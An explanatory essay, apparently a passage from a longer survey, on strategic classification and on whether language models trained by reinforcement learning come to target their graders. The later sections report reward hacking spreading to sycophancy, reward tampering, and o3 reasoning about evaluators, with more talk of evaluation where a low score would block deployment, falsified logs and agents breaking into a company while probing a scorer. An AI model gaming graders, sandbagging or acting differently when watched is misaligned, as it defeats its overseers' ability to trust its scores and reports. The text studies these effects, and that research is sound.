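If the bank says nothing, each extra point raises an applicant's chances by 1/48 and costs her 1/40 of the value of the loan. Nobody raises their score, and the bank wrongly refuses people between 600 and 620. If it publishes the threshold of 620, everyone above 580 raises their score to 620, and people between 580 and 600 get loans they will not repay. If it instead announces a range from 612 to 640, each point within the range is worth 1/28 of the loan, more than it costs, so anyone who starts raising their score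 continues to 640. This is worthwhile only for people above 600, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this recipe is optimal for uniform priors. The bank either releases a range whose upper end is as close as possible to 40 points above the qualification line (in this example's units) or releases nothing, whichever gives fewer errors. An open bank could have achieved the same result here by moving its threshold to 640, so the announcement is useful to a bank that can't or won't change its rule.

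One of their results holds for any prior over thresholds and connects with the enlargement set. Publishing the rule always gives the fewest wrongful refusals, but disclosing nothing never gives more wrongful approvals than publishing. A lender that mainly fears defaults therefore has a reason for secrecy that a university worried about missing good students lacks.

### Remembering earlier rules

In the models so far, the bank chooses one rule and keeps it. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies repeated interactions between a learner, such as the bank, and agents, such as the applicants, who act on forecasts of the learner's rule. Individual forecasts may be wrong, but they must be calibrated, meaning roughly that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Cohen and colleagues report that the paper works out how well the learner can do against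 such agents under some regularity conditions. In Cohen and colleagues' own model, the prior need not be calibrated and can be badly wrong, provided that it gives the real rule some probability.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who know the past rules but not the current one, as when a university publishes the cutoff scores of earlier years. An applicant estimates the current rule as a weighted average of all earlier rules, with weight 1 on the latest, γ on the one before, γ² on the one before that, and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ close to 0, she assumes that this year's rule is the same as last year's. With γ close to 1, she gives all past years nearly equal weight. Among the features she can reach, she presents those with the highest average approval.

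A graph specifies which features people can present. Each point is a possible set of features, and an arrow leads from one point to another if a person with the first set can present the second. The largest number of arrows leaving any point is k_out, the most options any person has. The largest number arriving at any point is k_in, the most kinds of people who could present the same features.

Shao and colleagues count the university's worst-case mistakes over a sequence of applicants, assuming that some rule in the family under consideration would make no mistakes if the university used it and applicants responded to it. Earlier researchers had shown that if the university announces each rule in advance, the number of mistakes is proportional to k_out · d, where d measures how hard the family of rules is to learn one case at a time. If the university hides the current rule, the best upper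 bound on mistakes that Shao and colleagues found is larger by a factor of about k_in/(1 − γ), ignoring a logarithmic term. They also proved that the factors k_in and 1/(1 − γ) are each unavoidable in some situations.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because applicants keep following an old rule after it has changed. In a simplified version of the construction, applicants to each department of a university can submit an exam result or a portfolio. Every department should accept exams, except for one that should accept portfolios, and the university doesn't know which one that is. It starts by accepting exams everywhere, makes a mistake at the unusual department and so learns which one it is. If it announces the change, applicants there switch to portfolios and it makes no more mistakes. If it doesn't, applicants remember that the department used to accept exams and keep submitting them, so the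 university refuses qualified people until the new rule outweighs the old one in applicants' memory. After a long period under the old rule, this takes 7 rounds at γ = 0.9, where 1/(1 − γ) is 10, and 69 rounds at γ = 0.99, where it is 100.

The factor k_in comes from what the university can learn from a mistake. If it announces its rule and an applicant has no way to get in, she has no reason to change her features, so the university sees her real ones. An applicant who doesn't know the rule may change her features in the false hope of getting in. Several kinds of people could have ended up with the same features, so the university learns that it refused a qualified person but not which kind of person she was, and it may have to test the possibilities one by one. Shao and colleagues found that the same loss can occur under an open rule if applicants with no chance change their features anyway,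 so the loss comes from the pointless changes that secrecy encourages.

A university can limit its mistakes by accepting every applicant whom at least one remaining rule would accept, and discarding each rule that wrongly accepts someone. It then makes at most twice as many mistakes as there are rules in the family, whatever the value of γ. This guarantee is useful when the family is small.

These worst-case results assume that an adversary picks the applicants and that the university does not randomise, so they don't show how much harm secrecy would do in a typical admissions season. Shao and colleagues don't know whether a single situation can force both factors at once.

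### Agents who learn from their own results

None of the agents in these models learns over many rounds from the scores of its own attempts alone. Ghalme and colleagues' applicants see m decisions on other people, and Bechavod and colleagues' groups see their peers' scores. Cohen and colleagues' applicants have a prior and an announcement, Jagadeesan and colleagues' have a blurred view of the whole rule, and Shao and colleagues' have the complete rules of earlier years. A language model in reinforcement learning has little besides its pretraining and the scores of its own attempts, and whether the price of opacity applies to it is a separate question.

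Shao and colleagues explain why agents who use a learning algorithm are hard to model. Researchers usually judge such an algorithm by its regret, which compares the agent's results with those of the best single action, repeated in every round. In strategic classification, the actions available to an applicant depend on her initial features, so the best single action may be unavailable to the next applicant. A variant called sleeping regret counts an action only in the rounds in which it is available. But guarantees on regret usually get weaker as the number of actions grows, and here every possible set of features is an action, so there may be infinitely many.

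One result does cover agents who mostly choose the option that past rules approved most often and occasionally try another. With just two possible rules and at most three options per applicant, the number of mistakes these agents cause can grow without limit, even if the decision-maker already uses the right rule, because the agents never entirely stop trying the wrong option. The mistakes can still become rare. An agent that experiments with probability 1/√t in round t makes only about 200 random choices in its first 10,000 rounds. These agents also know more than their own results, since they compare options by the average of all past rules, which includes how each rule would have treated the options they didn't choose.

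## The view that reward only reinforces what the policy already produces

Every applicant in the last section acted on some idea of the bank's rule, even if it was vague or several years out of date. A language model may not need any idea of how its reward model scores answers. If a policy learns to state wrong answers without hedging, the reason may be that its unhedged answers happened to score well and training made them more common. Turner makes the general argument for this in *Reward is not the optimization target*.

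### Turner's argument

In reinforcement learning, the training program uses reward to make certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Nothing in the procedure requires the network to represent reward or aim at it. Textbooks usually describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward, and many people conclude that a capable agent trained this way will want reward. Turner thinks they confuse the effect of reward on the agent with the agent's own aims. Because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant, he proposes "cognition-updater" instead.

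Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the routines that led to it, such as recognising trash and picking it up. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. He asks why it would press the button itself, since training has never strengthened any thoughts about buttons. A robot that cares about tidying up has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care less about trash.

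He doesn't claim that reward-driven agents are impossible. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. When someone eats pizza while thinking about how good it will feel, the reward may strengthen that thought along with the others, making the person slightly more of a reward optimizer. But the thought has to occur before reward can strengthen it.

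Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually reach the best policy, which seems to support the full-knowledge view, but Turner replies that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. Others object that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who mainly pursue it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for robots that look for red things.

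Similarly, one reward model gives too much reward for a confident tone. A policy that scores well with it might be trying to score well, imitating an encyclopedia, or just leaving out "I think", and its scores would be the same in each case.

Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which update the policy from sampled rewards without learning to predict the effects of its actions. He also says he had not yet analysed what changes when the policy starts as a pretrained language model.

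### What enters the update

The update rule in the first section multiplies the score r by the gradient of log p(y | x). It follows from trying to raise the policy's average reward on a prompt, Σ p(y) · r(y).

1. Only p depends on the weights, so the gradient of the average reward is Σ r(y) · ∇p(y).
2. The gradient of log p(y) is ∇p(y)/p(y), so ∇p(y) = p(y) · ∇log p(y). The gradient of the average reward is therefore Σ p(y) · r(y) · ∇log p(y).
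3. This sum is the average of r(y) · ∇log p(y) over responses drawn from the policy, so the training program can estimate it by drawing a few.

The reward enters only as a number, and its slope appears nowhere.

Most methods also subtract a baseline b, which can be any number that doesn't depend on the response. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, which makes the average of b · ∇log p(y) equal to 0. Replacing r(y) with r(y) − b therefore leaves the average update unchanged, but a well-chosen b makes individual updates much less noisy. If a reward model gives one answer 10 and another 11, then without a baseline, sampling either answer raises its probability by almost the same amount. With a baseline of 10.5, training raises the probability of the better answer when it is sampled and lowers that of the worse one.

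The difference r(y) − b is called the advantage. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that PPO trains a second network to supply the baseline b. GRPO uses the group's average score as the baseline and divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose two reward models agree on every response that the policy draws during a run and disagree about all the others. If the program uses the reward model only to score samples, two runs from the same random seed, one with each reward model, end with exactly the same weights. Training also changes the probabilities of responses that the policy never drew, because all responses share the network's weights, but it changes them in the same way in both runs. In the full-knowledge view, by contrast, the best policy depends on every score.

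### How long a rare exploit takes

Suppose a policy can give only two responses to a prompt, its usual answer and an exploit. The exploit has probability p = 0.0001 and scores D points more. A batch of 64 samples contains the exploit 0.64% of the time, or about once in 157 steps. In the other steps every response gets the same score, so with an average-score baseline the policy doesn't change.

The policy's preference for the exploit can be expressed as a single number, the log-odds z = log[p/(1 − p)]. The average reward is the usual answer's reward plus p · D, and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), so the gradient of the average reward with respect to z is

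p(1 − p) · D.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula, in which the gradient for each response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

The factor p makes a rare exploit slow to grow. If z rises at the rate p(1 − p) · D, the time that the exploit needs to reach a probability of one half is almost exactly 1/p, divided by D. But suppose that each step simply added a multiple of the reward to the log-odds. Then z would rise at the constant rate D and would only have to cover the distance log(1/p). In units where one step has a step size of 1, the times are:

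| Rule | Speed of the log-odds | From 1 in 10,000 to one half | From 1 in 100 million to one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | p(1 − p) · D | About 10,000/D | About 100 million/D |
| Adding the reward to the log-odds | D | 9.2/D | 18.4/D |

These are averages, and in real training the odds change in jumps. With D = 3 and a step size of 1, a batch that contains one exploit raises the exploit's odds by only about 5%. After first sampling the exploit, the policy must still sample it many more times before it becomes common.

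Competition from ordinary good answers can delay the exploit's growth further. In the Vanuatu example, the policy gave a hedged correct answer 70% of the time (reward 1), a hedged wrong one almost 30% of the time (reward 0), and the exploit once in 10,000 times (reward 3). At the start of plain gradient ascent without a KL penalty, the gradient for the hedged correct answer is about 900 times as large as the gradient for the exploit. The hedged correct answer gains probability so quickly that the exploit at first becomes rarer by about 8% per unit of time, even though it has the highest reward. Mei and colleagues show that the best response must eventually start to gain, but the delay depends on where the policy starts. They compare two starting policies that are almost the same but develop very differently. One gives the best of three responses 5% and the second-best 1%, and the other swaps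 these probabilities.

The faster rule is called Hedge. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) compares it with the ordinary policy gradient, and attributes the policy gradient's slowness in raising a response that has become rare to the extra factor p. Under Hedge, with fixed rewards, a response's probability after time t is its starting probability times exp(t · r), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the formula for the best policy p\* with β = 1/t, so the full-knowledge view describes exactly what Hedge would do. But Hedge needs the score of every possible response at every step, and a language model in training gets the scores of only a few.

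Common methods for language models are much closer to the slow rule. PPO keeps the factor p, and so does RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group. The natural policy gradient would come close to Hedge, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher*, 2025) consider it impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters.

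GRPO falls between plain gradient ascent and Hedge. If a group of 64 responses contains one exploit, dividing by the standard deviation gives the exploit an advantage of about 7.9, whether the reward difference D is 3 or 0.003. But the policy still has to sample the exploit, so while the exploit is much rarer than one in 64, its average growth remains proportional to its probability p. At a step size of 1, going from one in 10,000 to one half would take about 1,300 steps, compared with 10,000 for plain gradient ascent at D = 1 and 9 for Hedge. In this example, then, a GRPO policy would learn to bluff as fast from a reward model that scores a confident tone slightly too high as from one that scores it far too high.

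### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

If only sampled responses matter, a policy can learn very little from a reward model even when all its scores are accurate. Razin, Wang and colleagues made this precise with the reward variance, which measures how much the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt differ. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn at random from the policy. In the two-response case, where the exploit has probability p and the two scores differ by D, the variance is p(1 − p) · D². For D = 3, this is about 0.0009 when p is 0.0001 and 2.25 when p is one half.

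They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold, but the actual time can be much longer. In the two-response case, making the exploit 1,000 times rarer cuts the variance by about the same factor but makes plain gradient ascent take 1,000 times as long.

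The variance depends on how far apart the scores are, but accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, depends only on how often the model ranks pairs of responses correctly. A reward model can rank all pairs correctly while giving almost the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues proved that such a reward model can make training arbitrarily slow. Training can be much faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. Training time is then at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the policy's initial probability of producing that response.

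For their main experiment, they used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five more reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards while keeping the ranking. Then they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on each.

The sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly, while the rest ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. But its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five, and the true reward rose significantly more slowly with this model than with the others. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the inaccurate reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the correlation between a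 reward model's variance and the rise in the true reward was 0.83, though this figure comes from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be flat.

The advantage of the inaccurate models didn't last. With enough training, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, because the policies had begun to exploit the reward models' errors.

The same reward model can give similar rewards to all of one policy's responses and very different rewards to another's, because the two policies tend to produce different responses. If a policy always hedges, the bonus for confidence doesn't favor any of its responses over the others, so training doesn't push it towards confidence until it starts to leave out some hedges. So what a policy can learn from its reward model depends a good deal on what it tended to produce before training.

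This finding applies less directly to GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences in reward count as much as large ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that this helps when the differences are real and hurts when they are mostly noise. In its experiments with a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the responses. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which developers add a small extra reward to tasks that an agent usually fails. If every attempt in a group fails, the extra reward is the only difference between them, and GRPO scales it up to the size of the difference between failure and success. So a flat reward model can still change a GRPO policy quickly, though perhaps in a useless direction.

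### Habits that spread

A policy sometimes uses its exploits on tasks where it was never rewarded for them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that had learned to cheat in one simple environment also cheated on standard programming problems, though less often on the harder ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it received no reward for sycophancy. Training on sycophancy also raised the rate of code gaming, from 4.2% to 28.3%. One could take this as a sign that the models had learned a rule such as "do whatever the grader rewards".

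Defenders of Turner's view can reply that we should expect the effects of reward to spread across responses, because the same weights produce all of them. Turner suggests that reward changes a network most easily in ways that follow the concepts it already has. If an animal that already runs from wolves is frightened by a bear, it may learn to run from all large furry animals without having a theory about who is causing the frights.

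*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) models such spreading without representing graders. For each training prompt, its simulator keeps only the probabilities that the policy will solve the problem, hack the tests or do something else. It draws responses from these probabilities and weights each by its score relative to the others in its group, as GRPO does. It then adjusts the probabilities for every prompt, using estimates from earlier training runs of how strongly success on one prompt affects behaviour on another. The simulator predicted fairly well when hacking would take over in runs it had not been fitted to.

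The fitted numbers also rank the prompts by how much they spread hacking. For the top-ranked prompt, a counting problem about colouring a grid, one sampled program returned memorised answers for three inputs and 0 for all others. In that environment, clear hardcoding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that passed only the visible tests, but hardcoding eventually took over.

Deng and colleagues' results show that a model without beliefs can reproduce the spread of hacking within one pool of coding problems. They don't show that the policy has no beliefs, because the simulator tracks only behaviour and would fit equally well if a belief about the tests were causing it. The simulator also doesn't cover the jump from code to flattery. On the surface, the two tasks have little in common except that in both the policy gives its evaluator what the evaluator seems to want. The reply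 is weaker here because, although pretraining may well have linked the two behaviours already, if the link is that both please an evaluator, then the concept that spreads the habit is itself a rough idea of a grader.

In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that almost all reward hacking seen so far consists of finding unintended solutions, such as hardcoding answers to tests, whereas his original claim was about agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

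This supports his claim about what trained models usually do. But 8 in 33,000 is about one in 4,000, more than twice the exploit's starting rate in the two-response case. By the arithmetic above, further training that rewarded tampering could make it common. Turner also acknowledges there is no data on models that pursue reward without tampering, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. A commenter on the essay adds that some recent models "solve the task" in strange new ways that training never explicitly rewarded, which is hard to explain as repetition of reinforced actions.

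### Telling a habit from a belief

A researcher can separate the two explanations only in a situation where they predict different behaviour, such as the first section's switch to a reward model that rewards hedging. If the policy hedges once in 10,000 answers and the new reward model scores hedging one point higher, a policy with only a habit would take about 10,000 units of time under plain gradient ascent to hedge half the time, by the arithmetic above. A policy that acts on a belief about its grader could hedge in its next answer if it had information about the change.

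Hennes and colleagues give a simple example of the slow case. A player repeatedly tries to match an opponent's coin, which always shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the switch, a player trained by policy gradient almost never chooses tails, so it adjusts slowly even though it sees the payoff of both choices in every round.

How a behaviour spreads can also help distinguish a habit from a belief about the grader. A habit should spread to prompts that resemble the training prompts, whoever is grading, whereas behaviour based on a belief about the grader should change with the grader. A policy with a habit of confidence would bluff on a new geography question even if a note said a teacher would take off points for confident mistakes, and it might hedge on an unfamiliar legal question. A policy acting on a belief about its reward model would hedge for the teacher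 and sound confident on the legal question whenever it expected the reward model to score it. Højmark and colleagues' comparison of two copies of a model with opposite beliefs about the grader is a version of this test.

Exploits that appear on the first try would be even stronger evidence. Suppose developers described the handwritten reward from the first section in a document, and the policy then used exactly six different expressions of certainty in its first answers, just enough to reach the ceiling. Reinforcement of earlier answers could not explain that.

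Notes and documents can mislead a researcher too. A policy may follow a note about the grader simply because instruction training taught it to do what prompts suggest, so the test works better if the user asks for one thing and the grader is known to reward another. If the policy was trained with many graders, each described in the prompt, it may have learned a separate habit for each description. It would then adapt at once to any familiar description without having a general idea of graders, and a researcher could detect this only by testing it with a description unlike all of those.

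## The view that the policy brings and builds beliefs about its grader

The robot in Turner's example doesn't think about its reward button until it learns what the button does. But a language model has probably seen a lot of text about graders in pretraining, so it may begin reinforcement learning with expectations about what a grader will reward. If it later stops hedging, it may be because it expects hedges to lose points.

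Most evidence about a policy's initial expectations of its grader comes from research on reward models. Evidence about how training changes those expectations comes mainly from one OpenAI model, o3, whose written reasoning researchers examined at several stages of training.

### Learning about graders in advance

Pretraining text contains examples of many kinds of grader. Code repositories hold programs next to their tests, and teaching materials list the marks for each part of an answer. Papers about reward models are more specific, naming exploits and often explaining how to measure them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures style biases by counting features such as characters, exclamation marks and bold-text markers in a response. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark that covers length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy,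 sentiment and concreteness. The reward model that overrates a confident tone would fall under assertiveness.

A policy that had learned from such papers would have a list of things to try before it received any score. This matters because plain gradient ascent is slow to make rare responses more common. Suppose the policy expects graders to reward confidence, and so gives the exploit in the earlier two-response example once in 100 answers instead of once in 10,000. With a one-point advantage, the exploit then reaches a probability of one half in about 110 units of time, about 90 times as fast as it would from the lower rate.

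Nobody outside the labs can check exactly which papers a model's pretraining included, and papers from 2026 can't have influenced a model that finished pretraining in 2024. Published knowledge can also go out of date. *One Bias After Another* compares short and long correct answers to school mathematics questions, averaging 171 and 477 words. An older reward model scored the long answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalised long answers so heavily that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. A policy that padded its answers because of research on older reward models would score lower with these newer ones. But the old and new models shared a bias against hedging.

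### A common origin

A policy can also start out with some information about its reward model's preferences without any text about graders. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, and some of that model's preferences survive the finetuning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. It compared their scores for one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

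The base models already showed the difference, giving higher probabilities to the same kinds of words. To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both families with identical preference data and settings. The difference appeared again and was hard to remove with more data. So a policy and a reward model that both start from Llama probably agree on some matters of taste before training begins.

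The policy and the reward model may also agree about style. For each of ten language models, *One Bias After Another* measures how much more probable a response is under that model than under the others, and correlates this with the response's reward. The correlations were weak, between 0.08 and 0.12 on average for the five reward models. For some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked responses. The paper also cites earlier findings that reward models rank responses from their own model family slightly higher, and that reinforcement learning works better if the policy and the reward model share a base model.

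Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found a similar sensitivity in small reward models they trained on people's rankings of responses from 21 language models. The reward models strongly favoured some of the 21, mostly the ones that people also favoured. The reward models did much worse on new pairs in which someone had preferred the response of a usually less popular language model. Apparently they had learned to recognise each language model's style and used it instead of judging the response.

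Shared preference data, like a shared base model, can give a policy and a reward model the same odd preference. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) uses preference data biased towards responses that contain "AI". Reward models trained on these data scored the biased response higher in 62.6% to 96.8% of pairs, compared with 12.9% to 30.3% for four reward models from other sources. One of the biased models was trained by DPO, so it is a policy as well as an implicit reward model.

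This gives the policy an initial advantage, but it doesn't show that the policy has beliefs about graders. If the phrases a policy favours happen to score well, the policy can fit its scorer without having any belief that a scorer exists. A shared origin would support a belief only if the policy used its own preferences to predict the grader's. Researchers could test for this by asking a Llama-based policy to predict the scores of a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model trained on the same preference data. If the policy relied on its own preferences, it should predict the Llama-based model's scores more accurately.

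### Updating on a single score

Suppose that the policy does have beliefs about its grader. They can then take the form of a prior over possible graders, much like the prior over classifiers in Cohen and colleagues' model of loan applicants. If G is the rule that the grader uses and s is a score, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each rule:

P(G | s) = P(s | G) · P(G) / Σ P(s | G′) · P(G′),

where the sum runs over every rule G′ that the policy considers possible.

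Suppose that there are four candidates. The grader may reward correct answers, long answers, a confident tone or programs that pass the visible tests. The policy gives a long, confident, wrong answer, and it gets a high score. This would be surprising from a grader that cared about correctness and unsurprising from one that cared about length or tone. (The numbers are made up.)

| The grader rewards | Prior | Chance of a high score for this answer | Prior × chance | Belief after the high score |
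|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 4.2% |
| Length | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 56.8% |
| Confident tone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 37.9% |
| Passing visible tests | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.1% |

The fourth column adds up to 0.475, and dividing each entry by this total gives the last column. After one score, belief in correctness has fallen from 40% to about 4%.

The policy's beliefs in length and tone are still in the ratio of 3 to 2, because the answer was both long and confident and its score doesn't distinguish them. To find out which one the grader rewards, the policy would have to try a short, confident, wrong answer. Suppose this answer has a 0.1 chance of a high score if the grader rewards length, and the same chances as before if it rewards something else. If the answer scores high, belief in tone rises to about 85% and belief in length falls to about 14%.

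A strong prior makes the policy's beliefs change more slowly. If the policy starts out 99% sure that the grader rewards correctness, and divides the remaining 1% among the other possibilities in the same proportions as before, it is still 87% sure after a long, confident, wrong answer gets a high score. A second such answer with a high score reduces this to 27%.

The policy can also be wrong in a way that no number of scores will correct. Suppose the reward model rewards bold text, but the policy doesn't consider that hypothesis. If the policy's long answers contain more bold text than its short ones, it will become more and more certain that the reward model rewards length. Reading about known biases would help by giving the policy more hypotheses to consider.

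This is a model, not evidence that networks compute anything like it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score never enters the policy's network, so the policy cannot apply Bayes' rule to it, and one score usually changes the policy's weights only slightly. In the table, by contrast, one score cuts the odds that the grader rewards correctness by a factor of 15, and an agent with that belief would change its answers to every question at once.

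Reinforcement could still produce something like the update if the policy reasons in writing before it answers. Some attempts might begin by guessing that the grader rewards confidence, and others by guessing that it rewards accuracy. If attempts with the first guess score higher, training makes that guess more common, along with the answers that follow from it. But training reinforces guesses based on the scores that follow, whether or not the guesses are true. Suppose the grader rewards confidence, but the policy believes it rewards length. If the policy's long answers also happen to be confident, training will strengthen the wrong belief.

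### What researchers found in o3's reasoning

A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, gives some evidence on whether guesses like these become more common. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) examines this reasoning in o3. The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. The paper uses it for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt.

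One study gave the same tests to versions of o3 from different points in a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety or alignment training. Some were hard engineering tasks, and others checked for bad behaviour, such as falsifying a log or claiming to have finished an impossible programming task. Language models then read the chains of thought and flagged metagaming.

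The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% on the tests of behaviour, though this stretch of training had included no environments of that kind. The share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

Longer reasoning might have explained the rise, since a model that writes more will mention more things. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked this in the log-falsification test, where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant while the share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily. They also varied the model's incentives in a test where they told it that it was being evaluated. In one version, a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, a score below the threshold would. Talk of evaluation increased during training only in the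 first version, where the model had a reason to underperform.

The rise probably didn't come from a better ability to recognise tests, because the model didn't become significantly better over the same period at telling transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model's propensity may have changed instead. If so, the model largely brought its knowledge of evaluations to this stage of training, and the training made it use that knowledge more often.

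The model also increasingly searched its working environment for a grader it assumed was there. In one transcript it reasoned about whether a language model or a keyword search would score its reply, and in another about which answer would "maximize final reward". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked.

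Some of o3's ideas about its graders were wrong, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya give examples but no overall rate. For instance, a model may recognise that it is in an alignment test but conclude that the grader rewards obedience, when the test is about refusing dangerous instructions. During training, o3 considered an increasingly wide range of ideas about what the environment rewarded. An agent that updated on scores from a single grader should have narrowed its ideas, but o3 trained in many environments with many graders, and may have learned that it was worth considering several possibilities each time.

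The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to some outside source of oversight or feedback. The researchers found these uses only through extensive manual reading. An automatic monitor could easily have missed others, so the reported rates may be too low.

Metagaming didn't make the model behave consistently better or worse. In many of the behavioural tests, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose. Reward hacking in the training environments remained very rare throughout, so successful cheating probably didn't drive the increase in metagaming. Thinking about how someone will check a program can also help a model write a correct one, which may be why training favoured such thoughts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe metagaming as broadly useful for getting high reward.

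### After alignment training

OpenAI trained o3 further for safety and alignment before releasing it, and the effect on metagaming varied widely between tests. In the impossible programming task, the share of attempts with metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% at the end of capabilities training to 58.3% in the released model. In the test where a high score blocked deployment, that share rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

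In the log-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or it may still consider its grader but no longer write this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell which, and said they were working on ways to find out.

Alignment training might leave beliefs about graders in place because its grader rewards good behaviour. A model that acts on its guess about the grader can do well by guessing that this one rewards good behaviour. This takes only a small change in its expectations and no new aims. Similarly, in the Bayesian example, scores from a grader that rewards correctness would restore the belief that correctness is rewarded without changing the habit of guessing what the grader rewards.

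Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures cover different models, so they aren't comparable, and neither measures how often a model considers its grader without writing about it.

### The dispute over metagaming

The study started a long argument on AI safety forums. Critics object to its definition of metagaming because a language model receives only text and always has to infer who wrote it and what they wanted. Two developers might send nearly identical tasks, one having given no thought to marking and the other expecting the model to consider it as part of knowing what a good answer is. Reasoning about marking would be metagaming in the first case and ordinary diligence in the second. To tell which developer had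 sent the task, the model would have to think about the author, who is also outside the scenario.

Proponents' favourite example is a transcript in which o3 sees a benchmark question and has to judge whether the text is part of its developers' oversight. The model tries to recall which dataset the question came from. Critics find this reasonable, since the wording is ambiguous and a human reader would also want to know who asked and why.

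Defenders of the study agree the concept is loose but say there are clear cases. In one, the instructions told o3 not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considered using code anyway, worked out that someone could see this, and decided to obey. The worry is that it might have disobeyed if it had thought nobody was looking. Defenders also point out that the study doesn't describe metagaming as harmful in itself, and that the researchers looked for signs of a malicious persona and found none. The researchers say they included the confusing transcript to show how hard it can be to classify such reasoning as aligned or misaligned.

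This disagreement matters more for judging the model's conduct than for deciding what it knows, because a model must have some concept of hidden tests to think about them, whether or not its developer objects. Both sides accept that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and both cite Højmark and colleagues' experiments with contrasting beliefs.

Proponents and critics of this view disagree more seriously about how much behaviour these beliefs explain. Many of the annoying habits of recent models look like reflexes. When a user tells a model that its stock phrases don't work on him, the model may explain why they don't and then use them again. If it were acting on a belief about what pleases the user, or a judge who could see the user's reaction, it should stop. Critics infer that some simple judge once rewarded the phrases and that they have become fixed, much as Turner's account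 would predict.

On this view, models pursue scores flexibly mainly in situations that look graded, with a task, a test environment and a number to raise. In ordinary conversations about software design, they mostly just help. Similarly, a former student may use exam tactics in an exam without looking for a marking scheme at work.

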